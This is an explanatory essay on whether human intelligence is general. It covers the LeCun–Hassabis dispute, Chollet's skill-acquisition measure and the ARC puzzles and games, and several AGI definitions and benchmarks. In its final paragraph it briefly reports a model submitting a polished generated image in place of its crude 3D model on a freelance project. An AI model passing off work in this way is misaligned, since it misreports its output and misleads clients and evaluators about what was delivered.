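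Nobody has tested LeCun's prediction that people would see much worse if their optic nerve fibres were shuffled at random. Ferrets at MIT learned to see with rerouted nerve fibres, but the surgeons did not shuffle the fibres at random. The prediction is plausible, since artificial networks that look for local patterns also do much worse on photographs with shuffled pixels. A network that connects every unit to every pixel learns shuffled photographs as easily as normal ones, but it usually needs more examples than a local-pattern network to do well on normal ones.

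Even if the prediction is right, the bias is not unique to humans. Lin and colleagues pointed out that things in the physical world mostly affect what is near them, so any animal or robot with eyes would benefit from a preference for local patterns. Scrambling the nerve would show that human vision is specialised for a world with local structure, which is far broader than being specialised for human life.

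### Running a program and finding one

Hassabis based his case on the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. A universal Turing machine can run any program. He wrote that the human brain is an approximate Turing machine, and so are AI foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. "Approximate" is fair because brains, like all real computers, have limited memory. Someone with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any program by following its instructions one at a time, and Alan Turing based his machine on a person calculating in this way. A language model can do something similar by writing out its intermediate steps and reading them back.

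Being able to run any program is a very low standard. The programming language BF meets it with eight instructions. So does a new laptop, allowing for its limited memory, although it learns nothing until someone installs a program that learns. Hassabis made a much stronger claim, that with unlimited time, memory and data a general system could learn "anything computable". This doesn't follow from being able to run any program. For each computable pattern, a universal machine could run a program that predicts it, but a learner has to find that program from the data. Putnam proved that no computable learner can do this for every computable pattern.

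If brains are computable, Hassabis's claim is false when read as a claim about a single learner. It is true if it means only that, for each pattern, the brain's architecture could hold some program that predicts it, but a laptop is also general in that sense.

The physicist David Deutsch defends a more ambitious version in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", meaning they can come to understand anything that anyone could understand. In outline, he argues that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, including those in a mind that understands something. A human brain is such a computer, so another mind could have an advantage only in speed or memory, and people can increase both with tools. Deutsch thinks this makes humans different in kind from other animals, and that no idea is forever out of human reach.

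This is a serious argument against the idea that aliens or machines might have thoughts that no human could follow even in principle. But it treats being able to run a program as if it meant having the right one. Deutsch believes that people gain knowledge by guessing explanations and criticising them, and nothing in the theory of computation guarantees that anyone will guess right. An explanation that people could follow in principle might also be too long for anyone to read. If it took 10²⁰ bits to write down, a person reading 50 bits a second would need about 63 billion years to finish it. Deutsch would count that as a lack of speed, but in practice it would limit what humans can understand.

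In his reply about efficiency, LeCun makes the same point with neural networks. A two-layer network can approximate any reasonable function, but it may need impractically many units. For example, a two-layer circuit that detects whether an odd number of 30 switches are on needs 536,870,912 units if it recognises each odd pattern separately, while a chain that combines the switches one after another needs 29 steps.

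LeCun and three colleagues developed this reply in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny that they confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in all computable environments, and general intelligence, as Hassabis uses it, to mean adapting to any computable task given enough time and resources. They argue that humans can do neither. They doubt that brains are even approximately universal computers, and say it would matter little if they were. In their view, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems", and they feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

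They are right that people never have unlimited resources. But Hassabis was describing what a system could do without those limits, so a finding about what people do under those limits doesn't refute him. The "sliver" also shares the weakness of LeCun's calculation, because most possible problems contain nothing to learn. The remark about blind spots is harder to dismiss, since people would struggle to list the learnable tasks that never occur to them.

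### Whether Magnus Carlsen is good at chess

The two sides also drew opposite conclusions from chess. "We suck," LeCun said on the December podcast, explaining that human memory is too small to explore the tree of possible moves. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, two by each player, means considering 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, sequences. A person checking one sequence a second would need 17 days. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second and would have needed less than a hundredth of a second.

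Goldfeder and colleagues ask whether Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest player in history, is any good at chess. They answer that he is good only by human standards, and that people call him good because they judge chess by those standards. The best programs play far better, and writing one that beats him is no longer particularly difficult.

Hassabis was more impressed that humans "could have invented chess in the first place", along with science and the Boeing 747. He wrote that Carlsen may not play perfectly, given his finite memory and limited time, but that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering have done remarkably well. He has suggested a corresponding test of whether a machine could invent a game as good as Go rather than just play one.

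Carlsen's level is low on a scale that includes computers, but he did learn chess, so the comparison doesn't show that chess is outside the range of human learning. The low rating is also less objective than the paper suggests. Perfect play would provide a standard independent of humans, but someone would still have to decide how far from perfect counts as bad. Even the best programs would probably fall short of perfect play.

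With no time limit, Carlsen could even match the best chess program by working through its instructions on paper. At one step a second, he would need about 32 years to do what a computer running a billion steps a second does in one second. Hassabis would count this as something Carlsen can do and LeCun would not, solely because they allow him different amounts of time.

Inventing chess or the 747 is better evidence of breadth than playing chess well, because our ancestors needed neither board games nor aircraft. But people invent games that suit people. A game that no human could follow, or that every human could solve at once, would not have lasted 1,500 years. And thousands of engineers with written records produced the 747, so it is better evidence of what a civilisation can do than of what one brain can do.

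### The case for specialisation

*AI Must Embrace Specialization* separates two reasons for calling humans general. One is that an average educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as planning, moving around and understanding a scene. The paper objects that such a person can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. This objection confuses breadth with excellence, since someone can be competent at a hundred tasks without being outstanding at any of them.

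The other reason is that people can specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. The paper accepts that this ability is incredible but says that it works only "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". It cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers struggle with things people find easy, such as walking, and do well at things people find hard, such as chess. According to the paper, this is because evolution made people good at what they needed to survive. It also mentions echolocation, which many animals do far better than humans, although some blind people learn to locate objects from the echoes of tongue clicks.

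Moravec's paradox is good evidence that human abilities are uneven. The claim about the range is harder to assess because the paper doesn't specify which tasks humans evolved to address. If those tasks are only the ones that mattered to hunter-gatherers, then calculus and pointing home in a four-dimensional maze are counterexamples. If they include everything people can use their evolved abilities for, then the range is whatever people turn out to be able to learn, so the claim excludes nothing.

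The paper also argues that generality is a poor goal for engineers, because a system that spreads a finite supply of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, and one that concentrates on a few will do better. It presents this as a restatement of the no-free-lunch theorem, but the theorem is about averages over problems and doesn't involve energy. The argument also assumes that each task needs its own share of energy, but a child who learns one method of addition can do any of infinitely many sums.

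They have better evidence for a more modest claim, that devoting resources to one task often reduces performance on another. In biology, a species that copes with many environments is rarely the best adapted to any one of them. In machine learning, training a network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, which is called negative transfer. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry could match AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures extremely well because its designers built it for that job.

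But they make an exception for a system that develops specialised parts internally and sends each task to the right one. Such a system could still do both jobs. They describe the brain in similar terms, as "a system of systems". So a mind may be general even if all its parts are specialised.

### Earlier rounds

Chollet made a similar case in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI system improves its own design, uses its greater intelligence to improve it again, and soon far surpasses people. Chollet cited the no-free-lunch theorems and argued that intelligence exists only in relation to particular problems, bodies and environments. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He added that most human ability is stored in civilisation, such as in books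 and tools, so improving one brain would not be enough to start an explosion.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, replied that the theorems apply to an average over all possible worlds, nearly all of which have no order. People live in one highly regular world, and a mind needs to work well only there. He also argued that humans are more general than chimpanzees in an obvious and important sense, since humans have reached the Moon with brains that evolved to solve the problems of early humans.

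Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about the theorems. A system doesn't need to do well in random worlds to improve at programming, chip design and the other work involved in building AI. But his reply doesn't show that an intelligence explosion will happen, and it only slightly weakens Chollet's point about civilisation. The people who went to the Moon had brains much like those of their hunting ancestors, but they needed thousands of years of accumulated knowledge to get there.

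Blake Richards, a neuroscientist at McGill University, also cited the theorems in a 2022 interview to argue that no system could be good at everything. The usual reply, which Yudkowsky also gave, is that AGI doesn't have to be good at everything to justify people's hopes or fears about it. In 2025 Hassabis briefly conceded the theorem but still called brains extremely general.

### How much of the dispute is verbal

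LeCun was right that much of the quarrel is about vocabulary. He and Hassabis agree that a person with enough paper and time could run any program, and that finite systems have to specialise. By January 2026 they also partly agreed about engineering. Fortune (2026) reports that Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, but not through models built exactly like existing ones, and thought "one or two more breakthroughs" might be needed. LeCun had said in December that language models alone would not get there, though he dismissed predictions of AGI in a year or two as "completely delusional".

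Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter when they define the goal of a whole field. If researchers believe humans are general, they may aim to copy humans and neglect useful things that humans can't do. Goldfeder's group therefore proposes dropping the term and aiming for fast adaptation to useful tasks, whether or not people can do them. Others have kept the term but relaxed the standard, including Chen, Belkin and colleagues, who argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI already has human-level intelligence and that general intelligence doesn't require universality, since no human has that either.

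LeCun and Hassabis disagree about how wide the human range is among tasks that have some structure to learn, and changing their terms would not settle this. Hassabis calls human intelligence "extremely general" and LeCun calls it "ridiculously specialized", but neither offered a way to measure the range. Almost all the tasks in LeCun's total are ones that no mind could learn, and Hassabis's examples (chess, science and aircraft) are all things that humans have already done.

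## Chollet's argument that a human frame is necessary, and the ARC tests

Chollet agrees with LeCun that human intelligence is highly specialised, but thinks researchers should measure machines against it anyway. In 2019 Chollet wrote that a human frame of reference "is not only legitimate, it is necessary". His argument supports calling the frame legitimate much better than it supports calling it necessary. He also designed a test called ARC around knowledge that people seem to be born with. AI systems did badly on it at first, but by November 2026 the best one scored above 95% on all three versions.

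### Four premises

Chollet's argument has four premises:

1. Measuring intelligence requires a scope, because no learner is good at everything.
2. The value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective".
3. People would have no interest in a system whose scope did not overlap with theirs, and would not even perceive it as intelligent.
4. "At this time", tasks relevant to humans are the only scope that people can "meaningfully approach and assess".

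He concludes that a human frame is necessary, and therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put all intelligence on one absolute scale.

The need for a scope is well established, since the no-free-lunch theorems rule out weighting every problem equally. But the scope does not have to be human. Legg and Veness tested their agents on random programs, which are also a scope.

If the value of a scope is entirely subjective, nobody makes a mistake by choosing the human scope or any other. A marine biologist, for example, could reasonably prefer tasks that matter to octopuses. Subjectivity therefore makes a human frame legitimate but counts against the claim that it is necessary.

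Chollet's claim about what people would perceive as intelligent requires only that a system's scope of tasks overlap with the human scope. People and octopuses both find food and avoid predators, so a scope could include those tasks and still consist mostly of things no human can do. Chollet also says that people have a poor record of recognising intelligence in other cultures and other animals. If they have overlooked intelligence, their perception can't be the standard for what counts as intelligent.

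The conclusion therefore rests mainly on the claim that people can assess only human-relevant tasks. The words "at this time" limit this claim to the present, so it can't show that a human frame will always be necessary. The claim was too strong even in 2019, because people can often score a task they can't do. In 1874 the economist William Stanley Jevons thought it unlikely that anyone else would ever know which two numbers multiply to 8,616,460,799. Finding them by hand would take a very long time, but multiplying 89,681 by 96,079 to check the answer takes a few minutes.

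Chollet could reply that an examiner can score an agent on thousands of random programs without assessing it *meaningfully*, because the examiner may not know whether success on them matters. This concern is fair, since Chollet wants a test to predict success at other activities, and someone has to decide which activities are worth predicting. But it is a reason to choose tasks that matter to people, whether or not people can do them. For example, predicting the structure of a protein matters a great deal to people, and nobody can do it in their head.

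Chollet also allows that machines might one day have a broader scope than humans, and says they would then have intelligence beyond ours. An examiner would need tasks outside the human scope to discover this.

Chollet's argument works best as advice to researchers who want to build human-like intelligence, which is the goal he recommends. That goal requires them to compare their machines with humans, but researchers with other goals can use other frames.

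### Recognising an alien mind

A stronger defence would drop "at this time" and argue that people could never recognise a mind that had nothing in common with theirs. Two twentieth-century philosophers made arguments that could support this defence, although neither was writing about intelligence tests.

Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. On the usual reading, words get their meaning from the activities they are used in, and a lion's life is too different from ours. Elsewhere in the book, he calls shared human behaviour the "system of reference" for interpreting an unknown language.

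Donald Davidson gave a more detailed argument in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). Suppose a stranger makes the same sound whenever it rains. An interpreter can take the sound to mean "it's raining" only by assuming that the stranger has noticed the rain and is being truthful. Interpreting a whole language requires assuming that most of the speaker's beliefs are true by the interpreter's own standards. If that assumption never worked, the interpreter would have no reason to think the sounds were a language at all. Davidson concluded that the idea of a language nobody could even partly translate makes no sense.

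A similar problem arises with goals. An examiner can't score an agent without knowing what it is trying to do, and any behaviour succeeds at something. Even a stone succeeds at staying where it is. If a creature wanders past some food, it may have failed to find the food or succeeded in tracing exactly that path. The examiner can decide between these only by assuming that the creature wants something it would make sense to want. On this view, recognising intelligence at all requires some human standards.

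Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined people whose mental age never rises above nine and who therefore can't understand general relativity. A philosopher among them who adopted Davidson's reasoning would wrongly conclude that nothing lies beyond their understanding. Humans could be in the same position relative to some other kind of mind. This is a good reason to think that incomprehensible minds could exist, but it doesn't help an examiner identify one.

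William James pointed out in 1890 that if a card covers a magnet, iron filings press against the card and stay there, but if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he finds a way round it. An observer can therefore detect a goal by putting obstacles in a creature's way and seeing whether it reaches the same result by other means. The observer doesn't have to share the goal. Someone with no interest in dung can push a dung beetle off course, watch it correct itself, and discover that it is trying to roll the dung away in a straight line.

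This method still requires the observer to notice the result. A mind whose only goal was to control some quantity that no instrument could measure would seem to us to act at random. Davidson's argument therefore supports the limited claim that a frame must consist of tasks whose results people can observe and describe. These can include many tasks that people can't do.

### The definition of intelligence

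Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. The definition takes into account how much the system practises and also its priors, meaning what it knows or assumes before it starts practising. In slightly simplified notation, a system's intelligence is

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p × GD / (P + E)]

The average covers every task in the scope. For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it and ω is the value of reaching that level. The sum covers every course of practice that gets the system to that level, and p is the probability of each. The other terms are:

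- P, for priors, is the share of the solution's information that the system has at the start.
- E, for experience, is the relevant new information that the system gets from practice, as a proportion of the information in the solution.
- GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that is still missing from the simplest program that handles the practice cases perfectly, even when combined with what the system had at the start.

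Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long and two learners each start with 200 of those bits, so P is 0.2. The fast learner absorbs the other 800 bits the first time they appear, so E is 0.8. The slow learner needs much of the information repeated and receives 1,800 bits, so E is 1.8. If GD is 0.4 and the other terms equal 1, the fast learner scores 0.4/1 = 0.4 and the slow one scores 0.4/2 = 0.2. A program with the whole solution built in has nothing left to generalise, so its GD and score are both zero, however skilled it is.

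Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the simplest rules that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A learner that had stored both points and copied the label of the nearest one would have been right. Storing the points takes a longer program, which Chollet regards as necessary to prepare for an uncertain future.

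The measure therefore gives no credit for a task if the simplest rule that fits the practice cases also works on the later ones. Continuing 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 would normally earn nothing. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, deliberately reward agents for preferring simple explanations. Both positions are reasonable, and the difference between them shows how much a measure depends on what its designer wants to encourage.

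Chollet's measure also depends on a reference machine, because all the information terms are lengths of programs on a fixed universal Turing machine. As with universal intelligence, a different machine could change the scores considerably, and nobody can calculate them exactly. Chollet presents the formula as a guide for designing tests.

The human frame enters the formula only through the choice of tasks and their values. Chollet says that someone who wants to evaluate human-like intelligence should assign no value to tasks irrelevant to human experience. Someone studying octopus intelligence could assign different values and leave the rest of the formula unchanged. The definition therefore needs a frame, but the frame doesn't have to be human.

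Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, propose a definition that does not mention humans: an agent is more intelligent the more efficiently it can achieve more diverse goals in more diverse worlds with less knowledge. They do not specify how to measure diversity or weigh it against efficiency, so an examiner would still have to make those choices.

### Core knowledge in a puzzle

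Chollet thinks it is impractical to quantify everything a system knows, so he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. For a comparison with people, he uses core knowledge, a theory associated with the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. It describes four sets of assumptions that people seem to be born with:

- **Objects.** Things move as connected wholes, do not appear from nowhere or vanish, and affect each other only by contact.
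- **Agents.** Some things have goals and pursue them efficiently.
- **Number.** It is possible to compare, add and subtract small quantities.
- **Geometry.** Things have distances and directions, and can be inside or outside one another.

ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, originally contained 1,000 puzzles designed to require only this knowledge. The puzzles have an average of 3.3 examples each, in which a rule turns one grid of coloured cells into another. The test-taker works out the rule and applies it to a new grid, and every cell of the answer must be right. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours.

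In one of Chollet's puzzles, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. A one-row version could look like this, with R for red, B for blue and a dash for an empty cell:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R R – – – B | – – – R R B |
| Example 2 | B – – – R | B R – – – |
| Test | – B – – – R R R | ? |

Most people would probably answer – B R R R – – –. They see neighbouring red cells as one object and expect it to keep its size as it moves and to stop when it hits something. But another rule fits both examples: leave the blue cell where it is and reverse the order of all the others. This gives R B R R – – – –, which splits the red object in two. The examples alone can't show which answer is right, just as 2, 4, 6, 8 can't rule out 58 as the next number.

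Which rule is simpler depends on the language they are written in. The first rule is shorter in a language that has objects and contact among its basic instructions, but "reverse everything except the blue cell" could well be the shorter program in a language designed for lists. Core knowledge therefore determines which rule counts as simpler, as a choice of reference machine would. Chollet suggests that a program for solving ARC could start from a language with core knowledge built in.

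Pfister and Jud point out that Chollet's list of priors is incomplete. Several ARC puzzles use logical operations such as AND, OR and NOT, which are not on the list, and some use multiplication, which is on the list only if it counts as repeated addition. Chollet acknowledges that nobody knows exactly what people are born with, and that ARC may not capture it correctly.

Core knowledge is also not especially human. Chollet says it is ancient and that many species, particularly other primates, share much of it. ARC is human-centred mainly because of how he selected the puzzles. He included a puzzle only if at least one of three people with high IQs had solved it. This rule would have excluded a puzzle that used only objects and contact but was too complicated for all three.

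### Three versions of the test

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests. It has responded to rising AI scores by releasing harder versions.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Find the rule that changes one grid into another | The same, but with several steps or rules to combine | Learn a game without instructions |
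| Typical time for a person | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 8 minutes, if successful |
| Human result | 64% average on public evaluation puzzles | 60% average | 42% of attempts on public games succeeded |
| Early AI result | About 20%, in 2020 | Below 10% | 0.5% or less |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The human average for the first version comes from *H-ARC* (LeGris and Vong, 2024), which tested 1,729 people. The average was higher, at 76%, on the easier training puzzles. The average for the second version comes from *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post about a model that had scored 87.5% on the first version a few months earlier with a very large computing budget. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that the people who tried the second version were not a representative sample.

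*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the switch from puzzles to games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has at most seven kinds of action, including an undo. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. Designers must avoid letters, numerals, recognisable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green meaning "go". This rule removes a large human advantage, because Dubey and colleagues showed that familiar pictures help human players a lot.

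A player's score on each level is the ratio of the human number of actions to the player's number, squared, up to a cap. If the human figure is 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. The human figure is roughly the median among people who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who didn't finish. Later levels count for more, and time spent thinking doesn't count as an action.

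According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, about ten people tried each game, and at least two had to beat it for the game to be included. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore does not mean that a typical person can. The designers revised or excluded games that were too hard and kept 135 of the 414 candidates they tested, so the 100% is a result of the selection. Across the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, 145 of 342 attempts succeeded. All ten people who tried one game beat it, but only two of fourteen beat another.

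An AI system scores 100% if it completes every level of every game about as efficiently as the human median or better. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

These scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the model each frame of the game and carries information from turn to turn. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with a minimal harness that preserved only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing the 99.9% with an earlier model's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. The November scores probably come from the fuller harness, since GPT-6 appears in the same list with 99.95%. That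 harness seems better for comparing models with people, who can remember what they were thinking a moment ago. But even 62.7% was far above the 0.5% that the best model had scored six months earlier.

### What high scores show

High scores on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence that AI systems can learn unfamiliar rules quickly. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once the best models understand a game, they generally play about as efficiently as people. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

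These results weaken an objection that Pfister and Jud made to the first version. They argued that a program can solve those puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of known operations, because it can check each one against the examples before answering. With 50 operations, there are 6.25 million sequences of four. Most problems in life don't allow this, since people can't test their solutions in advance. In the games, trying something out uses up an action, so blind search gets a low score. The designers also rejected any level that random play would win more than once in 10,000 attempts.

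Counting only actions is still a choice about which resources matter, and it favours machines that use a lot of computation. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 private games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they beat. An examiner who scored by cost instead could rank people first.

The scores are weaker evidence of intelligence as Chollet defined it, because they don't account for priors. In 2019 he wrote that AI systems with more extensive priors than people should not take such a test. Today's models train on a vast amount of text before they take the test, and probably on similar puzzles as well. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and 6 magenta while solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had not mentioned them.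 Developers can also generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them, and train it on the correct solutions.

The games are better protected because the private ones were deliberately made different from the public ones. But outside help can still raise a score. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built using other public games. On another game, it scored 0% both with and without the harness. A high score can therefore partly reflect the intelligence of the people who prepared the system, which is why ARC Prize excludes specially built harnesses from its official results.

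Success on one version also doesn't guarantee success on the next. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the first version and 81.7% on the second, but only 2.55% on the games. In 2019 Chollet speculated that a system with human-level ability on ARC could do a wide range of tasks that people recognise. The best models now exceed that level, yet GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 fell short on Epoch AI's own work. ARC Prize doesn't regard a perfect score on the games as proof of AGI, because they have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

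A right answer also doesn't show that a machine thinks about a puzzle as people do. In the one-row example, a learner that reversed the cells would get both examples right without any concept of an object. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) therefore compares the rules that models infer with the concepts the puzzles are meant to test. Whether these match is important to anyone who wants human-like machines, but it matters less for generality, since a system that reached the right answers through unfamiliar concepts would be no less capable.

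None of the three ARC versions can show whether a system is general beyond human priors, because people can solve every task in them. ARC Prize (2025) said it looks for tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. So neither the low scores of early AI systems nor the high scores of recent ones show how general those systems are overall compared with people.

An examiner could investigate this by scrambling the puzzles, applying one fixed rearrangement of cells to all grids of the same size. The puzzles would contain the same information, but connected objects would become scattered dots, so core knowledge would be little help until the test-taker had worked out the rearrangement. People would probably do very badly. If a machine kept most of its score, it would have a broader range than people on these tasks. If its score collapsed too, it would probably be relying on much the same assumptions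 as they do. The examiner could mark the answers as easily as before, even if no human could solve the puzzles.

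## Three definitions of AGI compared: an educated adult, paid work and useful tasks

The ARC tests measure how well a system learns unfamiliar puzzles and games. Definitions of AGI usually cover much more, and three prominent proposals differ in the tasks they include. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and strength of its mental abilities. OpenAI's charter, which Goldfeder and colleagues quote and criticise, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Goldfeder's group would replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn tasks beyond human ability "that have utility".

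| | Educated adult | Paid work | SAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Tests of ten human mental abilities | Economically valuable work | Everything humans can do, plus other useful tasks |
| Weights | 10% for each ability | Not stated | Not stated |
| Success | Matching a well-educated adult | Outperforming humans | Learning to exceed humans, and learning fast |
| Resources | Time limits in some tests | Not stated | Not stated |

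A frame of reference can depend on what humans can do or on what they care about. The educated-adult definition relies mainly on what humans can do, while the paid-work and useful-tasks definitions rely more on what they care about.

### The abilities of an educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of factor analysis. Each ability counts for up to 10 points out of 100.

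| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put some nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
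| Long-term memory storage | Recall what yesterday's conversation was about | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a text as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 came out in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues' project page lists no newer models, so the totals are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026.

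*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, rates this definition highly for specifying whom it compares machines with. It also points out that the definition leaves open whether a system must act on its own initiative or need only do well when prompted.

However, the comparison group is not entirely clear. Hendrycks and colleagues say a score of 100% represents someone "highly proficient" in every area. Their sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Few graduates could answer all three, so the standard is closer to an ideal student than to a real adult.

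The battery also shares a limitation of factor analysis, which can detect only abilities that vary from person to person. The theory may therefore describe human differences very well and still omit abilities that matter for comparing people with machines.

An examiner also has to choose which resources a system may use. Hendrycks and colleagues describe web search as a "capability contortion" that covers up poor memory. They have a good reason, since looking up facts doesn't replace remembering last week's conversation with a colleague. But educated adults also look things up, and an examiner interested in what a system can get done would let it do the same.

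### How the weights decide the ranking

Suppose system A scores 90% on five of the abilities and 10% on the other five, while system B scores 50% on all ten. With equal weights, both average 50%. B's total is 50% under any weights, but A's is 10% + 80% × w, where w is the combined weight of its five strong abilities. Moving one percentage point of weight from A's weak abilities to its strong ones raises its total to 50.8%, and moving a point the other way lowers it to 49.2%. The systems stay tied only if the weight moves between two of A's strong abilities or between two of its weak ones.

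An equally weighted total depends on how the examiner divides the mind into abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues count storing and retrieving long-term memories as two abilities. If they combined these into one and weighted the resulting nine equally, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 61% without any change in what it can do.

"A Definition of AGI" acknowledges that other weights could be reasonable. It also says that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and it recommends publishing the whole profile with the total. This is good advice, but a profile does not rank systems A and B, so anyone who wants a ranking still has to weight the abilities.

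Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averaging the scores, because it lets strengths make up for serious weaknesses. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, penalises unevenness, so it gives A only 30% and leaves B at 50%. Fourati's measure averages the results of many such rules, from the ordinary mean to ones that penalise unevenness even more than the geometric mean. It lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% (the total Fourati uses) to 24%.

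A single zero would make a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. With the scores in the table, GPT-5's geometric mean is about 15% if its zero for memory storage becomes one in a million, but about 39% if it becomes one in a hundred. Fourati cites GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2 as support, since they are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another.

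Whether strengths should make up for weaknesses depends on what the system is for. A company that uses several systems can give each one the work it does best, but someone who relies on a single system has more reason to worry about its worst ability.

### Paid work and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI's definition also needs weights, because "most" work could mean most jobs, most hours or most of the money. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests AI systems on part of this work, using 240 freelance projects collected mainly through the platform Upwork. Professionals had charged about $144,000 in total for the projects, half of which took more than 11.5 hours. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and another a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

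Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's. The AI succeeds if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects on which it succeeds. In October 2025, the highest rate was 2.5%, achieved by an agent called Manus.

The choice of weights changes the ranking even at these low scores. Grok 4 completed 2.1% of the projects and GPT-5 completed 1.7%, so Grok 4 ranks higher if every project counts equally. Weighting the projects by dollar value puts GPT-5 first, because the projects it completed were worth $1,180 and Grok 4's were worth $858. The models differed by only about one project, so this is weak evidence about which was better.

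Scores then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, about twice the 20.8% of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

More generous resources explain some of the rise. For the July results, each system had up to 24 hours per project, over 30 professional applications and a second AI agent to criticise its drafts. The spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. But two other models tested in July scored only 6.3% and 8.3%, so better resources can't explain all of it.

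The index's high standard is reassuring, but the evidence for its consistency is weaker than it seems. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is likely when nearly all the work is bad. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. Human judgement still seems better than automated judgement. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive bathroom picture made with an image generator, although its actual 3D model was crude and untextured.

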